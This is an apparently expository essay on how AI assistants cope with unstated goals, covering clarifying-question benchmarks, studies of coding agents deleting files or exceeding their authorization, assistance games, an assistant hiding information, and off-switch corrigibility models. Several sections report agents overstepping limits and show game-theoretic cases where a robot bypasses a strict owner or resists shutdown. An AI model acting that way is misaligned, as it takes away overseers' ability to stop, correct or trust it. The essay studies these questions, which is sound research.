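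Three of the models asked questions regularly. Before submitting a plan, they uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that affected the best plan and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't. This small preference for relevant facts disappeared on the 17 larger tasks where the software could calculate each fact's value exactly. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four models, asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of those that didn't. The fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, hardly asked anything, but its plans still improved after the operator rejected them. Trial and error can replace asking if a failed plan does no harm, but in a real dispatch office the drivers may already have left by the time a plan is rejected.

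The rule about specific questions probably makes the failure rates higher than they would be in an office, where a colleague who hears "anything else I should know?" would mention the broken-down truck. The rule doesn't explain why the models asked about irrelevant facts almost as often as important ones, because it applied equally to both.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. It reports that in tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. Of the models' 609 questions, 24% concerned something the user had left out and 53% concerned something the user had already said. Some of this repetition was reasonable, since agents often asked for confirmation when users had said they wanted to review an action first. Even when agents in the information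 tasks asked about a missing requirement, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases.

### Vague requests in real use

People often leave things out because they don't yet know what they need to say. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) compared the first and last versions of questions that three junior researchers asked an AI research assistant. The first versions tended to leave out the scope of the question, the right terminology and the researchers' preferences.

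Three people is a tiny sample, but vague requests are also common in much larger ones. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analyzed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from April and May 2026. About half (49.7%) contained some friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down. In 42.0% of those, the user's request was vague and the model guessed wrong. In another 18.8%, the friction came from the vague request alone. Vague requests therefore contributed to friction in about 30% of all conversations.

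That doesn't mean a question would have helped in 30% of them. The researchers counted rounds of clarification as friction, so a model that asked more questions might score worse. A language model did the labeling, to protect users' privacy. The researchers had checked it only lightly, testing each type of label on ten public conversations and revising the instructions until the model got all ten right.

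The sample excluded Anthropic's agent products, where a wrong guess can change somebody's files. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and 44% of those misreadings followed an instruction with an important gap. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. (The 44% is approximate, because the model that labeled the causes agreed with human experts only 72% of the time.) Other developers complained instead that agents kept asking for confirmation after being told to stop asking.

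In practice, coding agents seem to ask rarely. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source programmers agreed to share. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work in about half.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favorable picture, based on 500,000 sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software company Cosmic, summarizing these results, puts the rate for the most complex tasks at 16.4% of turns. The gap surprised Baumann and colleagues, though different users, tasks and months may explain part of it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right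 moments. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request.

Neither 3% nor 16% is clearly too low. If nothing in the other 97% of turns was worth asking about, then asking in 3% is right. Judging that requires knowing what each user left unsaid, which session logs don't record. The Ask2Decide researchers know what was left out because they wrote the missing facts themselves, but they also decided how often something important would be missing. Experiments can show whether agents pick good questions, and usage records can show how often people have to correct them. The share of real tasks in which a question would have been worth the interruption is still unknown.

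### Acting without permission

An agent that doesn't ask may do things its user never allowed. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs and checked whether they did more than the user had asked, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it could touch, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed only that statement. It seems to have treated the missing limits as permission when it should have asked about them.

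Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, studied the problem across a wider range of work, including email, travel and finance. In their opening example, a user asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete, and it deletes some of them itself. She loses only promotions, nothing important, but she had asked for suggestions. The researchers turned 44 documented cases of overstepping into 286 tasks and tested four models on them in 6,864 runs, all with simulated environments and users. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference.

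The test tasks don't support the researchers' claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond what the user authorized in one of them. The researchers built the tasks from cases where agents had already overstepped, and each task includes something that could lead the agent to do so again. The rate for ordinary errands could be much lower.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software around it, the reasoning effort and the type of work. This doesn't prove that asking caused the difference, since agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to notice. The simulated user also had a fixed intent and would refuse anything outside it, however often the agent asked, whereas real users get tired, change their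 minds and misread questions.

### The cost of asking too often

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action. Users agreed 97% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions were probably safe, but many users seem to have stopped reading the requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request for approval with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

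At the desk, the robot might ask "May I bin these?" An owner who wants the papers gone will say yes, but so will one who wants them kept, out of habit, unless they are attentive. The question is therefore worth 4.4 points multiplied by the chance that an owner who wants the papers kept is attentive. That is 0.75 points for an early question, when the chance is 17%, and 0.22 for a late one, when it is 5%, though both interrupt the owner equally. Each unnecessary question also makes the owner less likely to read the next one.

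The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also explaining why it had replaced most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they did pay attention to some questions. In another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a coding session but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An agent will probably get more careful answers if it asks about the plan rather than individual commands.

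The agent should also ask early. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that build whole software projects, notes that a missing requirement can affect a project's basic structure. An answer that would have required only a small change to the plan at the start may later require rewriting much of the code.

Agents can also combine asking with acting. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents handle everyday tasks, includes two ways to deal with missing information without stopping. The agent can go ahead while asking its question, or go ahead and say what it has assumed. The robot could put the mug in the sink, stack the papers and leave a note asking whether to throw them out. If the owner replies that evening, the robot's expected score is the same 5.8 points as in the waiting example, and neither of them has had to stop work. This works because the owner can still keep the stacked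 papers. If the robot had thrown them out and the trash had been collected, the owner's reply would come too late to save them.

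## Acting alongside a person who knows the objective

So far, the robot has only watched or interrupted the desk's owner. But an owner who wants the papers kept also wants the robot to learn this, and can act in ways that help. For example, someone showing a new colleague where the tax records go might file the first sheet slowly, with the label facing outward, even though that is a worse way to file it.

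An *assistance game* treats the person as a second player on the robot's team. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it in 2016, under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. It has these parts:

- a set of world states, S, which both players can see
- a set of actions for the person, Aᴴ, and another for the robot, Aᴿ
- a transition model, P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which depends on both players' actions
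- a set Θ of possible objective parameters, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor, γ

At the start, θ is drawn at random and only the person sees it. On each turn, both players act, see what the other did, and earn the same reward. The person's policy can depend on θ, but the robot's can depend only on the states and actions so far. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected total reward.

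The hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues has nearly the same components, but it treats the person as part of the environment, with fixed habits, whereas here the person can change what they do because a robot is watching.

### Learning and helping at the same time

In the older approach, the robot first collects evidence and settles on a reward function, then maximizes it. In an assistance game, a single policy does both, so the robot can act, watch and ask in any order.

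Shah, Freire and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that a robot behaves better if it learns the objective while acting, because it can plan around what it will learn later. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for somebody who is busy elsewhere. It doesn't know which filling she wants, but every pie needs a crust, so it makes the crust and leaves the filling until she is back. In another, the robot might find worms in the apples, and it doesn't know whether she wants wormy apples in her compost. It asks only if it finds worms. A robot that had to finish its questions before starting work would have to ask about worms without knowing whether there were any, or do without the answer.

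The person's best behavior changes too. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' office-supplies example, the person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. A person working alone would make two staples, and the robot would conclude that it should make 90 more staples.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
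|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 points to gain 4.1 from the robot. The same reasoning applies whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. An expert working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people steering a robot around a grid. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. A person who was trying to teach also visited the other good area. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better afterward if it had learned from the teacher rather than the expert.

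A person can show a robot what they want even by doing nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a person and a robot making either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). Each can prepare one ingredient per turn, and the robot starts with the meat, which both meals need. In the best solution, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich waits, because bread would fit either meal. Since someone who wanted soup would have started on the tomatoes, the robot infers that the person who waits wants a sandwich, and makes it. In games with three ingredients, this pair always made the right meal, while a robot that assumed the person was working alone got it wrong up to half the time.

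These examples assume that the person knows θ. In *The assistive multi-armed bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) consider a person who is still learning what they like by trying things, while the robot sees what they try but not how much they enjoy it. Here too, when the robot helps, a person whose choices show how the last one turned out can do better than the person who does best alone.

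### A robot that can't take a hint

If the robot ignores the person's signals, the person may have no way to correct it. Lazarski and Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows this with a block-building game that starts with two stacked blocks. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth, and they score +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one.

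Let b be the robot's initial probability that the person wants the wide shape. Suppose the robot assumes that the person makes no mistakes and chooses as if working alone. Somebody who wants the wide shape has to put the block at the side. Somebody who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so puts it at the side half the time. When the robot sees a block go at the side, Bayes' rule gives

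P(wide | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.25, the probability rises only to 0.4. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If the person puts the third block on top instead, the robot is certain they want the tall shape and puts the last block at the side. Either way they end up with the tall shape, and a person who wants the wide one can't prevent it. This happens whenever b is below 1/3, because 2b/(1 + b) is then below one half. Modelling the person as more rational wouldn't help, because the formula already assumes they make no mistakes.

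To escape this limit, the robot has to consider why the person chose the side. It imagines somebody who knows that a robot like the one just described is watching, and that this robot usually, but not always, makes the move it thinks best. With b = 0.25 and the noisily rational formula at β = 1, the imagined robot puts its block at the side 40% of the time after a side block and 88% of the time after a top block. The imagined person can therefore expect these scores:

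| | Third block at the side | Third block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Person wants the wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Person wants the tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Somebody who wants the tall shape now has a reason to put the block on top, because that move makes the imagined robot certain of the goal. A block at the side therefore suggests that the person wants the wide shape. If people always pick the better of the two moves, seeing a block at the side makes the real robot certain that the person wants the wide shape, whatever b was, so it puts its own block at the side.

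Less careful people send weaker signals. If the person also follows the noisily rational formula with β = 1, the probability the robot assigns to the wide shape rises only to about 0.40, no higher than before. With β = 3 it reaches 0.67, which is enough.

Lazarski and Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies for the whole game if two conditions hold. The best signals for each goal must differ from those for every other goal, and signaling must not lower the players' score below what they would get if the robot had known the goal from the start. The blocks example meets both conditions. The office supplies example fails the second, because a person whose θ is 0.49 has to give up 0.02 points to signal the goal.

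However, the person may not be signaling at all. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot that mistakenly looks for signals from someone who is simply doing the task always does worse than one that makes the opposite mistake and takes a teacher's behavior at face value.

In the blocks example, suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape. A robot that takes moves at face value always builds the tall one, so it fails 25% of the time, whether or not people signal. A robot that reads signals never fails with people who send them perfectly. With people who don't, it fails whenever someone who wants the tall shape starts at the side, which is 37.5% of the time. Reading signals is therefore the better policy if more than a third of people send them.

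Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that reads signals gives people more control over the result, even if its model of them is wrong. That is true for people who have worked out how the robot responds, because they can get either shape by choosing where to put one block, but it is less true for first-time users.

There is little evidence about what people do. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study, which they call "very preliminary", and found some signs that people teach a robot they are working with. In their simulated kitchen, the players made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the person signaled. When the person didn't, the rate fell to about 70% if the person was rational and 40% if the person also made random mistakes.

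### The cost of finding a solution

When two players each have private information, each has to plan for everything the other might know, and the running time of general methods grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier, because θ is the only private information and the person has it from the start. Imagine a coordinator who doesn't know θ but gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "make tomatoes if you want soup, and wait if you want a sandwich". The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. To follow the solution, the robot only needs to track the current state and its belief about θ.

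Each rule assigns an action to every possible θ, so the coordinator has |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| options on each turn. Even in a kitchen with two ingredients and six recipes, where each player has three actions (counting doing nothing), that makes 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 options.

Malik and colleagues found that most of these can be ignored. The person knows θ, so once the robot has a plan for responding to each of the person's actions, it is easy to work out the person's best action for each θ. If the plan starts with action aᴿ, its value is

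V(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max over aᴴ of Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V_next(s′, θ),

where V_next is the value of whatever the robot plans to do after seeing aᴴ. Only the robot's three actions are left to search. With three recipes, the time to solve the game fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.31 seconds even with six. The method also works for people who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend on how much each action is worth to them.

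These methods compute both policies in advance, and then somebody has to get the person to follow theirs. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study players who have to learn to work together as they go. In each of T rounds the person wants something, which may differ from one round to the next but doesn't depend on what the players have done. The person acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see a shared reward between 0 and 1. Their *assistance regret* is

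α × (the most that any fixed pair of policies could have earned) − (what the players earned),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how demanding the comparison is.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give both players efficient algorithms whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4) when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The person's algorithm rarely changes its plan, and the assistant's adapts quickly to each change. The regret falls to about √T if the players agree beforehand on a code in which a string of the person's actions spells out an entire new policy for the assistant, because the assistant then doesn't have to discover the policy by trial and error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over 10,000 rounds the players fall short of 63% of the best possible reward by at most 0.1 per round without the code and 0.01 with it.

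A simple case shows why efficient algorithms can't guarantee more than 63%. Suppose the owner has a few gestures with no set meaning, and the robot knows many tidying routines, each of which suits some of the owner's moods. The best code links each gesture to one routine so that the chosen routines cover as many moods as possible. Finding it is a *maximum coverage* problem. Repeatedly picking the routine that adds the most new moods always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP. An efficient learner that beat 63% in the long run would exceed this limit, because it would find better codes by playing the game. Such a learner may use random numbers, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' limit on learners holds unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for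 every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The 63% is a worst case, and a particular household might do much better. The other assumptions seem more restrictive. The person has to follow the prescribed algorithm, which few desk owners would do, and the assistant has to see the reward after every round, which the desk robot never does.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, gave up guarantees and trained neural networks on a much larger game. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Only the person sees the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Each correct change to a block earns both players a point, and each incorrect change loses them a point.

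Training the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed. Most of the blocks it placed early on were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from building. In their own method, a network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. The assistant then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, as a chess program does.

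The assistant also needs a simulated person to practice with. Simulated people who simply maximized reward, with or without some random noise, built much faster than real ones and produced the worst assistants. The best results came from combining planning with imitation of five real players, whom the researchers had recorded in 18 sessions. This is how different assistants did with that simulated person:

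| Assistant | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. After a practice round, each built the same house four times: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They liked how it responded to corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

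This is good evidence that assistance games can work with more goals than anyone could list. It is weaker evidence that they beat the usual method of training chatbots, because the imitating assistant was trained using only the first stage of that method, without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. A simulated user would have a task that the assistant can't see, and a judge that knows the task would score the whole conversation. Asking questions would then help the assistant score well, and fooling the user into thinking it had succeeded would not. But somebody still has to write task descriptions that capture what users want, including the things users forget to mention.

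### Why a helpful assistant might hide things

In all these games both players see the same world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the world and ask whether an assistant that shares the person's goals would ever hide information from them.

Suppose an assistant installs software on a machine that isn't logging errors, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it would score 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and scores 0. With a log, the person runs it only when the installation has worked, and scores 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns the log on, even though the log exposes its failures.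 Training on human ratings can instead reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

An assistant can sometimes help a person by removing options. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of ten versions of a program. The assistant knows which ones will work on this machine but can't tell the person. Its best move is to remove the ones that won't work. If the person knows that the assistant does this, they learn more from the shorter list than they would from the full one.

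In another example, which is closer to a trick, a person is choosing between two computers that differ only in processor brand, which hardly matters to them. The assistant will later have to choose computers for the person and needs to know whether they prefer ones built for graphics, so it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and sees which one the person picks.

An assistant may also hide details because people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the better setting and its value, while a short summary gives only the better setting. After reading the summary, a noisily rational person with β = 1 treats the better setting as worth its average value, 4, picks it 98% of the time and scores 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, they pick the better setting almost always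 when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and score 3.86 on average. The gain from hiding the manual is tiny, and it depends on the assumption that people are careless when little is at stake.

If the two players can message each other freely, and both use messages as well as possible, the assistant has no need to trim the list or disguise the computer. But real messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to arise in practice. They call it interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. However, someone who doesn't know the policy couldn't tell from a shortened list whether the assistant had removed the versions that don't work or the ones it would rather not install.

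### Serving several people

The person's signals are trustworthy because the person and the agent share one objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of several people with competing objectives to later work. They suggested that it would resemble *mechanism design*, the part of economics that looks for rules that work well even when people pursue their own interests.

Suppose Ann and Ben share the desk. Keeping the papers is worth 3 points to Ann, and binning them is worth 2 to Ben. A robot that maximizes the total should keep the papers, assuming a point means the same for both of them, though finding such a common scale is an old problem. But the robot has to learn these numbers from Ann and Ben, and Ben benefits if it overestimates his. He can get the papers binned by claiming that this is worth 10 points to him, or by making a show of throwing sheets away whenever the robot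 is looking. A sole owner who exaggerated would only mislead their own assistant, but a robot with two owners has to consider whether each is trying to inform it or to get their own way.

A standard remedy in economics is to charge people for the loss that their wishes impose on others. Ben would have to pay 3 points to have the papers binned, which is more than the 2 he would gain, so he would have no reason to exaggerate. This requires something like money, which people who share a desk seldom use to settle such things. Without payments, no rule solves the problem in general. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule doesn't involve chance and can lead to three or more outcomes, such as filing, stacking or binning the papers, then either one person always gets their way or somebody can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences.

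## Whether an agent unsure of its objective accepts correction

Suppose the desk robot, working for a single owner again, is carrying the papers to the bin when the owner reaches for its off switch. If the robot is certain that the papers should be thrown away, it has a reason to block the switch even without a survival instinct, because it can't finish the job once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same is true of almost any task. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people stop or change it.

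Russell claims that a machine unsure of its objective has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Researchers have since worked out in some detail the conditions under which this is true.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to one decision. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. Both want the person to get as much value as possible. The robot moves first and has three choices:

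- It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

If the person never makes a mistake, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. A person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting earns max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The same must be true on average, so

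E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is what the robot expects from waiting, and the right side is what it expects from the better of acting and switching off. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. This is the value of information again, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good.

The proof works only because the person's decision depends on U. Suppose the action is worth 2 on average and a faulty switch turns the robot off at random half the time. Leaving the switch alone is worth 1 on average and disabling it is worth 2, so the robot has a reason to prevent random shutdowns, but not shutdowns by a well-informed owner.

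Real owners make mistakes. As before, let p be the probability that the papers should be binned, which is worth +10 if they should and −10 if they shouldn't. If the owner switches the robot off, the papers stay where they are, for 0. (This leaves out the option of stacking them.) Let e be the probability that the owner makes the wrong decision, whichever decision is right. Then:

- Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.
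- Waiting is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e.

Waiting beats acting only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if the owner is more likely to be right than the robot.

| Probability that the papers should be binned | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the owner is never wrong | Waiting is better if the owner errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
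| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

An owner who is right 95% of the time can therefore stop a robot that is 90% sure, but not one that is 99% sure. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect owner, and any chance that the owner is wrong gives it a reason to go ahead.

People would sometimes want a robot to ignore an attempt to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because it already has the right objective and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. But an overconfident robot also ignores competent adults who try to switch it off.

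For more general cases, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the person is noisily rational. The robot's gain from waiting is then

σ² × (how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is large if the robot is unsure and the person's choices depend strongly on U. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

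Under the noisily rational model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 0.2, an owner choosing between 0 and 10 points picks the worse option about 12% of the time. If the choice is between 0 and 100 points, the error rate is about one in 500 million. A robot that uses this model will therefore defer most readily on the biggest decisions. But real people aren't nearly infallible on important decisions, so a robot with a more realistic model of them would defer less.

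Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because the robot still has to choose which action to propose. A robot that knew nothing about its owner's wishes would be as likely to suggest burning the owner's papers as filing them. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as unsure as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

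### Careless owners and strict ones

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the robot to have any belief and the person to make any pattern of mistakes. On their account, waiting beats acting when

(chance that the action is bad) × (average harm) × (chance that the person stops it)

is greater than

(chance that the action is good) × (average benefit) × (chance that the person stops it anyway).

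The two kinds of mistake can lead the robot to opposite choices. Suppose p is 0.6 and the owner, who has almost stopped reading the robot's requests, never refuses a good plan and refuses a bad one only 5% of the time. The first product is 0.4 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.2 and the second is zero, so the robot waits for approval. If a stricter owner refuses every bad plan but also 95% of the good ones, the products are 4 and 5.7, so the robot goes ahead without waiting.

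The robot therefore has a reason to get around the strict owner but not the careless one, even though the strict owner would never let it throw away papers that mattered. The calculation is correct if the robot's probabilities are correct. But people want an off switch largely in case those probabilities are wrong, and then the strict owner is the better safeguard.

### When the machine knows things the person doesn't

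In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. But an AI system that has read every file on a computer may know much that its user doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each player some private information and ask which pair of policies is best.

In one example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the code is either legacy or modern, with all four combinations equally likely. Only the user knows the version, and only the assistant knows the type of code. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

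| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, users with version 1.0 expect −1 from the code and refuse, while users with version 2.0 expect +2 and accept, so the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is then worth 1 on average, and modern code is worth 2.5 because users with version 1.0 still refuse it and users with version 2.0 accept it. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking its user, even though the user is perfectly rational and has the same goal.

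If the user knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without losing anything. If the assistant knows everything the user knows, it never needs to. It would be natural to assume that between these extremes, giving the user more information makes the assistant defer more. Garber and colleagues show that it can do the opposite. Their example has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

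| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. Users with version 2 accept, the others refuse, and the average is 1. If the user can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only about code B, for an average of 1.33. The user can then infer from the request that the code is type B, and can refuse on 1.0 and accept on 1.1. Users who see only a "1" can't use this information because they can't tell those two versions apart.

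Letting the assistant and the user communicate can help. In the first example, if the assistant can tell the user which type of code it has, the user can make the right decision every time. The average rises to 2, and the assistant can always ask. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed never needs to bypass the user. Some systems can't do this, such as one that summarizes a million log entries in one paragraph. When the assistant couldn't convey everything, Garber and colleagues found cases where allowing it a slightly larger set of messages made it defer less.

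### Learning the person's preferences first

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a learning stage before the robot's decision. The person first tells the robot some preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot uses these preferences to estimate how much the person would like a new recipe. It then serves the new recipe, sticks with the old one or lets the person choose. The person sometimes picks the worse of two similar options.

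"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if a person sometimes makes mistakes when choosing, a robot certain of the person's tastes never lets the person choose. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for the robot to defer to such a person, though not always sufficient. If asking carries even a slight penalty, a robot that is certain doesn't defer even to a person who makes no mistakes.

Whether the robot defers also depends on whether it keeps a measure of its uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. It never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, but it sometimes did when it kept even a rough measure of its uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't build AI systems on models that give no measure of uncertainty, because such systems "risk disabling their own off-switch".

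That wording overstates the result. The simulated robot had no switch to disable, and Benavoli and colleagues count every decision not to ask as disabling one. The original game also treats acting without permission and resisting shutdown as a single choice, although they differ in practice. A robot that throws away the papers without asking may still stop when the owner shouts, and most people would accept an assistant that seldom asks as long as they can interrupt it. A robot can resist only if it expects the interruption to be a mistake and has some way to prevent it.

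### Errors in the robot's own model

The theorem assumes that the robot's belief about U is reasonable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of how a single programming error can affect the robot. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's value and can tell the robot what to do. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the robot calculate the −50 as +54.

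A robot with this error prefers the risky action in both cases, so nothing the person says can change its choice. In 5% of all games, the robot has the error and the action is a disaster. These games lower the person's average score by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the person's expected score is negative whatever instructions they give. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help. The robot may be quite unsure which case it is in, but it believes the action is good in both, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to stop.

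In Carey's view, a shutdown button is meant to work when everything else has failed. If the robot obeys the button only when its prior, its reward function and its model of the person are all correct, the button will fail when people need it most.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether people should want robots to be obedient. The robot in the paper receives an order at each step and tries to learn from the orders what the person wants. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. If the person does make mistakes, the robot gradually learns to follow good orders and ignore bad ones, and it serves the person better than a robot that always obeys. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch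 on manual driving by accident.

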